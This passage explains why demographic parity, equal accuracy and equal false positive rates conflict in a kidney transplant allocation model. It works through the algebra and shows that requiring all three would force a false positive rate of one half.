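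The three criteria at the top of the table received between 85 and 97 percent of the weight, and they conflict. The share of a group that the model flags consists of true and false positives, and its accuracy consists of true positives and true negatives. Subtracting accuracy from the flagged share leaves the false positives minus the true negatives, which is (1 − *p*) × (2 × FPR − 1), where *p* is the group's base rate and FPR is its false positive rate. Demographic parity and equal accuracy together require this difference to be the same in both groups. If the false positive rates are also equal but the base rates differ, the false positive rate must be exactly one half.

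The three priorities can coexist as weights, because a designer can give up a little of one to gain more of another. If a committee made them requirements, the model would have to predict a transplant for half of the patients who will not get one. Such a model would be almost useless to a surgeon, because a single kidney may have thousands of possible recipients and go to at most two of them.
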